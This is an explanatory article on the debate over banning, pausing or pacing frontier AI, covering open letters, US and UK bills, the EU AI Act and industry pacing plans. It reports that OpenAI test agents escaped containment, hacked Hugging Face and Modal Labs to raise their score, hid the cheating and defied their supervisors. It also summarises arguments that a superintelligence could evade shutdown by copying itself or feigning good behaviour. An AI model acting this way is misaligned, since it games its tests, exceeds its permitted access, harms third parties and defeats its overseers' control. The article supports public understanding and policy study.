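# Ban, pause or public warning: how society should respond to AI

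## What is being proposed and how the debate arose

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners, legislators and the heads of AI companies have argued over whether and how society should hold back the development of artificial intelligence. Some want to ban the most powerful systems, while others want to pause or slow development. Others think the urgent job is to show the public AI's harms, so that people and their legislatures can decide what to do. Many others reject both restraint and alarm.

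Most of the debate concerns frontier AI and superintelligence. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though bills and public statements define it differently. People use the terms for the various measures loosely, so those terms need defining at the start.

- A ban forbids developing or using something and has no end date. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI.
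- A conditional ban ends only when stated conditions hold. Signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence want a prohibition that stays until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support.
- A pause is a temporary halt, voluntary or imposed. An open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories for one of at least six months.
- A moratorium is a pause that a law, treaty or formal agreement imposes. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed one on 14 July 2026, which, as the law firm Linklaters describes it, stops state environmental permits for very large new data centres for a year.
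- Pacing means deliberately slowing development without stopping it. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to back an international framework for this, in a petition called Pacing the Frontier.
- The awareness approach means making AI's harms widely understood, through campaigns, labels, education or disclosure (a duty to tell users, the public or a regulator stated facts about an AI system). It forbids nothing by itself. The one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of May 2023 is an example.

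The term "restraint" covers bans, pauses and pacing, but journalists often ignore the differences between them. When Maine's legislature approved a temporary halt on large data centres, Budion (2026) called it both a moratorium and a "ban" in one sentence of *Landmark data center moratorium passes Maine Legislature*.

Awareness is the hardest of these to classify, because it can lead towards a ban or replace one. A campaigner may publicise the risk of extinction to win votes for a prohibition, or in the belief that informed people will make one unnecessary. In Colorado, legislators kept a form of disclosure but gave up some of the restraint. The state passed an AI Act in 2024, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information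 Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

### What the proposals would restrain

People who favour a "ban on AI" may want to stop different things. A ban on superintelligence would target systems more capable than people, but it could also cover today's products, depending on how it is drafted. A pause on training would target the handful of companies that can afford the largest training runs. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the March 2023 letter, suggested setting the limit by compute, the amount of processing used to train a model, because most researchers treat it as a good proxy for how powerful the model is. Such a pause would not affect products already on the market or most AI research.

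Other proposals restrict particular uses of AI, such as deepfakes, automated phone calls or autonomous weapons, rather than the development of models. These rules would apply to anyone who deploys a system for those uses, even if the model is small.

American law has gone furthest in restraining AI through limits on data centres, the buildings that house the computers, though mostly for reasons that have little to do with superintelligence. New York's order covers sites that use or could use 50 megawatts or more. Maine's bill set the threshold at 20 megawatts, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. Local governments have been more active. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new construction. *More cities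 move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reported figures from the election encyclopaedia Ballotpedia showing that voters had decided 47 local ballot measures on data centres in 2026 by the day after the November midterms, and that the side favouring tighter control had won 46 of them.

This lopsided result is poor evidence of support for halting AI. The count combines new restrictions with the rejection of proposals that would have encouraged building. The complaints Greenwood lists are about electricity, water, noise, emissions and the cost of new infrastructure, and a voter can object to all of those while using a chatbot daily. A developer that one city rejects can also apply to another, so local moratoriums slow frontier training only if a great many places adopt them.

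### Two statements in 2023

A milder appeal preceded the modern debate. In a January 2015 open letter, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts called for research into AI's effects on society and how to avoid its pitfalls, but not for a halt to AI development.

Eight years later, the Future of Life Institute did ask for a pause. Its letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), came out in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium". During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The letter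 did not specify how anyone would check that the laboratories had stopped, as Fortune (2023) noted at the time.

More than 30,000 people signed the letter, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Musk, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Pranksters forged some of the early signatures before the institute tightened its checks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. Timnit Gebru, who studies AI's present harms, thought the letter focused on science fiction at the expense of problems people already had.

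No laboratory paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was also complaining that the letter lacked technical nuance, so his statement hardly counts as compliance. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, gave the institute's own assessment after a year, which was that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up.

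Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told The Guardian (2023) that he had never thought the letter would stop the companies, which he saw as caught in a "race to the bottom". In the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said he supported the letter because he wanted "to make the growing fears of more and more AI experts known". By that account, the demand for restraint served the same purpose as the awareness approach.

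It is harder to judge how well the letter did this. In the same press release, the psychologist Gary Marcus, another signatory, said that after six months there had been plenty of talk but no new laws. By the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre could point to an executive order from President Biden that made developers share safety test results with the government, a declaration by 28 countries at a British summit on AI safety, and the European Parliament's vote for the EU AI Act. The institute has an interest in linking these developments to its letter, but the link is loose. The EU AI Act, for example, already existed in draft when the letter appeared.

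The second statement of 2023 asked for much less, and more powerful people signed it. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a single sentence saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of three of the laboratories that had declined to pause two months earlier. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

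The sentence contains no policy. Its aim, according to a preamble quoted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, was to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the worst risks seriously. Common knowledge is stronger than private belief because each person knows that the others believe it too, and so can say it aloud without looking like a crank. This is close to a pure form of the awareness approach. The lack of policy also explains why company chiefs signed, since they could do so and go on training models. Critics objected to this, and some suspected a public relations exercise by firms that gain when people think their products are enormously powerful.

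### The summer of 2026

For the next three years, the demand for a slowdown came mainly from outside the companies. That changed in 2026. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Anthropic became the first frontier laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, warning that AI might soon be able to build its own successors with little human oversight.

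Then, on 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported a break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion that an autonomous AI agent system had driven "end to end". An agent here is an AI model that carries out a task by taking a series of actions on computers without a person directing each step. Five days later, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing their hacking skills in a closed environment, but they got out, reached the internet, and broke into Hugging Face and a second company, Modal Labs, to do better on the test. In a statement carried by FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026), OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident".

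The known damage was modest. Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site, though it was still checking whether customers' data was involved. The breach caused alarm because of how it happened. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) ranked it among the first documented cases of an AI agent driving an attack; in earlier cases, people had used AI as a tool. For years sceptics had been able to dismiss a system that escapes containment in pursuit of a goal as a thought experiment, but OpenAI, one of the world's best-resourced laboratories, had now produced an example by accident. Outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises working out what had happened. By September, the assessment in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is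 getting harder* (2026) was that laboratories could no longer guarantee to keep such agents inside their tests, and that researchers did not expect better security alone to fix this.

The security breach changed the views of Altman, who had been among the leading advocates of speed. He said it was the first breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused its model training in response, which no laboratory had done after the 2023 letter. He has since told reporters that he discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials. Pacing the Frontier, whose signatories include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, says that competition prevents any one company from slowing alone. Tegmark had given much the same explanation in 2023, but now it came from people inside the companies. This shift among a thousand or so AI employees does not show how far the wider public moved.

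### The other "AI moratorium"

In American politics, "AI moratorium" has also meant a freeze on state laws about AI. This is nearly the opposite of a halt to AI development, because it restricts legislatures and gives AI labs more freedom. The best-known version was a ten-year freeze in the Republican budget bill of 2025, which would have made states choose between enforcing their AI rules and receiving federal money for broadband. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, after 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general had joined the opposition. The senators were protecting the states' power to regulate AI, though a reader could easily mistake a headline about the vote for news that the Senate had refused to halt AI.

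After that defeat, Republicans in Congress tried again to override state AI laws. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that they were circulating new language by November 2025. In December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft bill that would override, for three years, state laws on developing AI models. The bill would also require the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to a million dollars a day. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that federal law would then limit state protections instead of setting a minimum for them. As of late November 2026, Congress had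 passed no such override. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the draft's two lead sponsors, now wants a narrower bill that would let stricter state laws stand.

### Which comes first, understanding or limits

Hardly anyone in this debate thinks society understands AI well, but people disagree about what to do in the meantime. Many would let people learn from experience, with good information and honest warnings, and set limits once it is clear what needs limiting. Others would set limits now to give society time to learn. The signatories of the 2023 open letter wanted a pause so that experts could work out safety rules, and Senator Mark Lawrence defended Maine's data centre bill as a chance "to absorb and understand" the effects.

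Much of the debate depends on whether anyone could still respond after the first grave failure. Fraud, lost jobs and higher power bills arrive gradually, so legislators can see them and correct course, if late, but they could not do so if an AI system permanently escaped human control. Aguirre therefore argues that companies that experiment until something becomes clearly dangerous will stop too late. The Hugging Face breach is consistent with both this view and the view that society can learn from experience. Laboratories and investigators learned a great deal from it, and it did little harm. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that this major warning shot "might be the last one we get".

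The 2023 letter can also be read both ways. Laboratories have trained models well beyond GPT-4, and the feared catastrophe has not happened in the three years since, so a sceptic can fairly say that a limit set without knowing where the danger lay would have been in the wrong place. A defender can answer that the pause was meant to produce tested, shared safety protocols, and that in July 2026 a leading laboratory still could not confine its own agents to a test.

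## The case for prohibiting superintelligence and the most harmful uses

People who want to ban superintelligence argue that nobody can reliably control an AI system more capable than people, and that if such a system escaped, people could not regain control. They accept that nobody can tell in advance which system will be the first dangerous one, and for that reason they say the law has to stop developers some way short of it.

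The best-known case for prohibiting superintelligence is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit older than any of today's leading AI laboratories. They argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with roughly today's methods and understanding.

### Why control might fail

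Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies make AI models. Programmers write the instructions for ordinary software, but an AI model comes from a training process that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers so that the model's outputs score better. The engineers end up with a system that works, but they only partly understand why. Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as grown.

A finished AI system can pursue goals that differ from what its training rewarded. The authors' main analogy is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it gave people a taste for sugar, which helped when calories were scarce. People now satisfy that taste with calorie-free sweeteners, and they use contraception. Similarly, a model that behaves helpfully in training may have acquired drives that produce helpful behaviour there but different behaviour once it has more options.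 The authors think a superintelligence with almost any goals would have uses for energy, materials and freedom from interference, and that people would be in its way even if it bore them no malice.

The obvious weakness of the analogy is that developers can look inside an AI system a little and retrain it a lot when it goes wrong, while evolution could do neither with an animal. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that retraining mostly teaches a system to behave well while its developers can still correct it.

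In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test to improve their score. They also tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were going against their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. This is some evidence for the gap between intention and behaviour that the book describes. But the agents were still pursuing a score that people had set for them, and one failure of control in a weaker system does not prove that control must always fail. The argument for a ban requires only that nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence.

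Some people doubt that anyone is trying to build superintelligence. When Soares told Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment that the companies are "explicitly racing towards" AI that exceeds people in all mental tasks, Bateman replied that many people see such talk as public relations aimed at investors. Soares said he takes it seriously, partly because his institute has been around longer than the companies. If he is wrong about their aims, a narrowly drawn ban would do little harm, because nobody would be doing what it forbids.

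### Why a failure might be final

Engineers usually learn to make things safe by watching early versions fail. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this method does not work for superintelligence, because the first serious failure could leave nobody able to fix it. A system smarter than its operators could foresee that they would switch it off, and might copy itself elsewhere or behave well until they no longer could. Developers could not settle the matter by testing the system beforehand, because a test is safe only if the system cannot take over, and they need to know how it behaves when it can.

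Most of the case for a ban depends on this premise, but the failures so far have been recoverable. Hugging Face found and closed the breach, and sceptics can take some comfort from that. Supporters of a ban reply that operators' success in stopping weak systems doesn't show what strong ones would do. The reply is fair, but it leaves the premise very hard to test, since only the catastrophe itself would confirm it, so people have to judge it largely on the reasoning.

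### Why the line comes early

The claim that nobody can predict at what point AI becomes dangerous is better supported. OpenAI did not expect its agents to escape and took nearly two weeks to notice that they had, according to a September 2026 press release from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

The same release lists promises that the companies had made. Meta undertook to "stop development" and OpenAI to "halt further development" if they could no longer operate their systems safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Each promise depends on the company recognising when it has reached that point. Sanders and Casar complain that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. That is unfair to OpenAI, which did pause training over the breach. But it paused after its agents had got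 out, as a supporter of a ban would have predicted.

Even so, the conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. Someone could accept all of them and still think the benefits worth the risk, or expect a rival country to go ahead regardless. The argument also does not specify how far below the danger point legislators should set the limit. Since they do not know where that point is, cautious legislators have reason to keep lowering the limit towards systems that people already use. Both bills introduced in 2026 have this problem.

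### The Statement on Superintelligence

The demand reached a wide public in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build such a system safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". By July 2026, at least 71,390 people had signed, 5,000 of them through the campaign group Ekō.

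The signatories are unusually varied. The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates among them, along with religious leaders and political figures from the left and right. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

The ban is conditional, and its two conditions rest on different arguments. Requiring scientific consensus addresses the worry about control. Requiring public buy-in reflects the democratic view that a few companies should not make a choice this large for everyone, and it would let the public refuse a superintelligence that every scientist thought safe. Sanders argues similarly when he objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". The signatories do not say who would decide when either condition is met. A strict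 reading of "broad consensus" would let a determined minority of researchers keep the ban in place for decades.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, criticised the lack of detail about how a moratorium would work. The writer Scott Alexander replied that a statement of consensus gives people a reason to work out the details. Legislators in two countries had bills within a year, which supports Alexander's argument. However, both bills came weeks after the Hugging Face breach and might have come without the statement.

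The statement calls for a ban and also tries to build support for one by raising awareness. Its preamble says it aims to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Andrea Miotti, who founded the British campaign group ControlAI, takes the same approach. In December 2025 he complained that "most lawmakers still have not heard about superintelligence and its dangers", in remarks carried by California Insider, and his group tries to inform them. More than 125 British parliamentarians now belong to its coalition, according to the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who is a member. They have endorsed "binding regulations on the most powerful AI", which does not necessarily mean a ban.

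### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of superintelligence, and the bill would make it illegal to develop or deploy a system that meets either one.

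- It has, or someone could easily modify it to have, capabilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over a broad range of domains or tasks.
- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The wording may have changed before the bill was introduced. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report on the finished bill, paraphrases the first definition as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability and adds the destruction of humanity to the second. Dropping "match" would make the first definition's threshold slightly higher.

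The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also impose a pause on the most advanced systems below that level until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence is running and has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system. The pause has no end date, so its length would depend on how quickly the government built the department. If Congress created the department but refused to fund it, the pause would continue without a vote to extend it.

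The department would monitor frontier systems from development onwards, advised by a board of independent experts. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands or mounting cyberattacks, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which Common Dreams explains as losing the right to do business.

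A foreign-policy clause commits the United States to preventing superintelligence everywhere, through international agreements, coordination with allies and tools such as export controls. The case for a ban requires a commitment like this because a superintelligence that escaped control in another country would be just as dangerous to Americans. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty for the same reason, and their institute has drafted one. But the clause only sets a goal for diplomats, while American companies would have to stop as soon as the law took effect, whatever other countries did.

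Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said of superintelligence that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Associated Press considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. The Stop Rogue AI Act, a rival proposal announced the same day, would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for deploying agents.

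### Would it ban models already on sale?

On a plain reading of the sponsors' summary, the leading commercial models of late 2026 would already fall within the definition. They write software, translate, draft contracts and answer advanced science questions at least as well as most people can, which is surely "a broad range". The summary does not specify whether "human" performance means that of an average adult or of the best expert in each field. The models easily meet the average-adult standard. Against the best experts, the answer would vary by field, and a court would have to decide how many fields were enough. The phrase about easy modification broadens the definition further, because a model restricted by its developer's safeguards would count if someone could easily remove them.

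OpenAI released its model Astra on the day Sanders and Casar announced the bill. Its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which generally means AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Brockman was promoting his company's product, so he isn't a neutral judge, but a prosecutor could quote his statement as evidence.

The Statement on Superintelligence sets a much higher threshold. Its preamble describes systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which excludes any model that human experts still beat on a fair number of tasks. A person could therefore sign the statement and oppose the bill without contradiction.

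The bill's second definition is closer to that, because no model on sale is known to be able to disempower humanity. But "undermining" a government is a looser test, and someone could argue that a model that writes good enough propaganda meets it.

The text as introduced goes further than the summary. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it also bans "precursor" traits, meaning anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six of them. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, including inside their own company, and the criminal penalties apply to recklessness as well as intent. Two of the traits are the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors said when they introduced the bill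 that today's models can do both. Reason, a libertarian magazine, concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' current products.

This follows naturally from the argument for a ban, though Reason presents it as a drafting failure. If a ban has to stop development before AI becomes dangerous, it must forbid the traits that lead to danger. If models on sale already have those traits, developers have already passed the limit. Someone who fully accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's premises should probably welcome that result.

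The sponsors have not defended it in those terms. In a television interview excerpted in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described the target as AI so powerful that it "goes beyond human capabilities to control it or turn it off". That description would spare most current products, but it is much narrower than the definition in his own summary. The plan for a department that removes dangerous capabilities from models also suggests that the sponsors expected many existing systems to survive in modified form.

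Some critics support part of the bill. Gary Marcus, who signed the 2023 pause letter, supports a federal AI agency and could accept a temporary pause, even one of several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he opposes a "permanent, unilateral ban". Others, such as the technology think tank ITIF (2026), object mainly because society would lose benefits.

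### The narrower target

By November 2026 Casar was pressing for something smaller. He posted "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more capable AI. He then told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be a priority in the next Congress and might win Republican votes. He described a conditional ban that would last until people had better control of the situation. Representative Ro Khanna had already announced a temporary ban in September (Common Dreams, 2026, *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*). Also in September, the head of the Future of Life Institute asked every country to halt the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement" (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

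The narrower ban fits the argument because if AI systems design their successors, capabilities could rise faster than people can test them, making the danger point even harder to foresee. The ban would also restrict what laboratories do with their models internally, so chatbots and coding assistants could in principle stay on sale.

A ban on recursive self-improvement would still probably restrict work that is under way now. The day before Casar's post, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Drafters would have to specify how much help from AI is too much. When asked how his ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which, as Reason notes, uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never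 defines it.

### The British bill

Campaigners in Britain have tried to write that definition. Miotti's group drafted a bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, and Sobel introduced it in September 2026. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the published draft, counts a system as superintelligence if it could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, displace or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Human-level cognition is not the test, so a model that outperformed every doctor and lawyer in the country would not count unless it also posed that threat to national security.

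The draft deals with precursors by type, and treats each differently.

- Compute. Designated suppliers would keep a register of who buys it, how much and, as far as they know, for what purpose.
- Dangerous skills. The draft names hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing weapons or other high-risk technology, in each case without meaningful human direction. The Home Secretary would set precautions that stop developers from materially improving these skills, such as filtering the training data.
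- Automated AI research. The draft bans this outright, but only where the AI acts with "material autonomy", which means that it shapes the direction of the research and no person has approved each important stage in advance.

That last clause is the most useful in either bill. It would let an engineer use an AI assistant to write code but stop a laboratory from handing over its research programme to AI. Lawyers would argue about what an "important stage" is, but they would at least be arguing about how people supervise the work, which an inspector can examine.

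The draft does not outlaw existing products by name or level of ability, though it could outlaw their successors. OpenAI's agents showed in July that they could already hack without human direction. Under the draft, deliberately making a model materially better at hacking counts as facilitating superintelligence, and good intentions are no defence, so a firm that trained a model to find security holes and fix them would risk prosecution. Individuals could face life in prison. Companies could be fined £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order that the models involved be destroyed.

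Like the American bill, ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* calls for international action. It would require the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide ban and hold a ministerial meeting on the subject at least once every six months. It presents the domestic law as a first step towards a global agreement.

The bill is unlikely to pass. Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that backbenchers' bills seldom do, and Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government has declined to support this one while it considers narrower measures on national security. Sobel has argued that his effort will force ministers to confront the threat, and on that view the bill is useful as a warning even if it doesn't become law.

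### Bans on particular uses

Other people want to prohibit certain uses of AI because they violate rights, and their argument does not depend on any claim about superintelligence. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, has argued that people should be free to rule out some kinds of AI altogether as "too harmful for the public". Her example was biometric surveillance in public spaces, where cameras identify people by their faces or bodies. Passers-by have not agreed to it and cannot realistically avoid it. Making the system more accurate does not remove the objection, because it would then track people more effectively. Opponents therefore want a ban, although safety standards might be enough for other products.

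The main law of this kind is Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025. Its original list prohibits AI systems that:

- manipulate or deceive people in ways that distort their decisions and cause significant harm;
- exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social and economic circumstances, with similar results;
- score people on their behaviour or character, where this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment;
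- predict that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits;
- build facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
- infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons;
- sort people by biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation;
- identify people remotely in public places in real time for law enforcement, with exceptions.

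In 2026 EU legislators moved to extend the list of banned practices in Article 5 of the AI Act to cover systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The highest fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

The exceptions matter most for the practice West singled out. Police may still use live facial recognition to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. They normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first. Searching recorded footage falls under separate, looser rules. The Act also exempts military and national security uses. West spoke before the EU had settled the text, when people expected it to ban such surveillance outright. The final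 law is weaker than the ban she wanted.

Still, Article 5 is in force, and neither superintelligence bill is close to taking effect. Article 5 was easier to write because the harms were familiar, there was an identifiable company or public body to fine for each one, and nobody had to forecast what a future model might do. For the same reason, it offers little protection against a loss of control. OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test, before any customer had put them to a use that a regulator could forbid. The Sanders-Casar summary has the opposite gap, as it does not address police scanning faces in a crowd.

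## The case for a pause or a slower pace

Many people who fear losing control of AI want more time rather than a ban. They think developers could learn to build very capable systems safely, but that capabilities are improving faster than developers are learning to make them safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

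### What the time would be for

Safety researchers would spend some of the extra time studying current models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capabilities could "greatly reduce the risk" of something going seriously wrong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written in September after the Hugging Face breach, he noted that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group. He worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

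Institutions need time because making law is slow. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and its first prohibitions did not apply until February 2025. By then, companies had released several generations of models. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei listed five areas of policy that he thinks need rethinking, including tax and the balance of power between state and society, both of which governments rarely change quickly.

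Time would also help people defend themselves against what new models can do. In April, Claude Mythos found flaws in widely used software. An attacker with such a model needs only one unpatched flaw, while defenders have to find and patch as many as they can. Anthropic put off training its next model this autumn and used part of the delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

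How urgent this seems depends on how fast a person expects AI to improve if nobody intervenes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who favours a slowdown, thinks much of the disagreement comes from these differing expectations, though in *The Pacing of the Frontier* he also lists disputes about how dangerous a given capability is and what governments could do about it. Someone who expects steady progress over decades will assume that research and law can keep up without help. Amodei changed his mind because of the speed of progress, which he says has increased drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors.

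### From a worldwide halt to a request for tools

PauseAI, a campaign group that Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, makes the strongest demand. It wants an international treaty that halts training of the most powerful general-purpose models until developers know how to make them safe and keep them under democratic control. The halt would have no set end date, so it is closer to a conditional ban than to the six-month pause in the 2023 letter. It would also stop more work than the Statement on Superintelligence, which would let companies keep training stronger models that fell short of superintelligence.

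In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their intervention, it would have arrived in 2030. The group calls the scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the delay would come from slower research, more openness from the laboratories and a wider spread of power among companies and countries. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and life in the scenario still changes quickly, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s.

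Amodei's proposals are milder still. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026). His September plan had three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for competitors.
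2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

In a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk also backed the call, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back, according to a hostile essay by a veteran AI researcher, *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026).

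The November essay turns the plan into five principles for American legislation.

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory for every frontier company.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, with no human intervening in the process or understanding it.
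- The government would pace the frontier by blocking models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The speed limit is the most specific of these proposals. Amodei suggests a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially (passage quoted in full in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). During the wait, nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models, but the developer could still sell it to customers.

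Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment, and Amodei says the company may lengthen it over time. Anthropic promises only that it will not use the new model for its own capabilities research during those two weeks. As worded, the promise would let a competitor buy access on the first day and use the model for the same kind of research.

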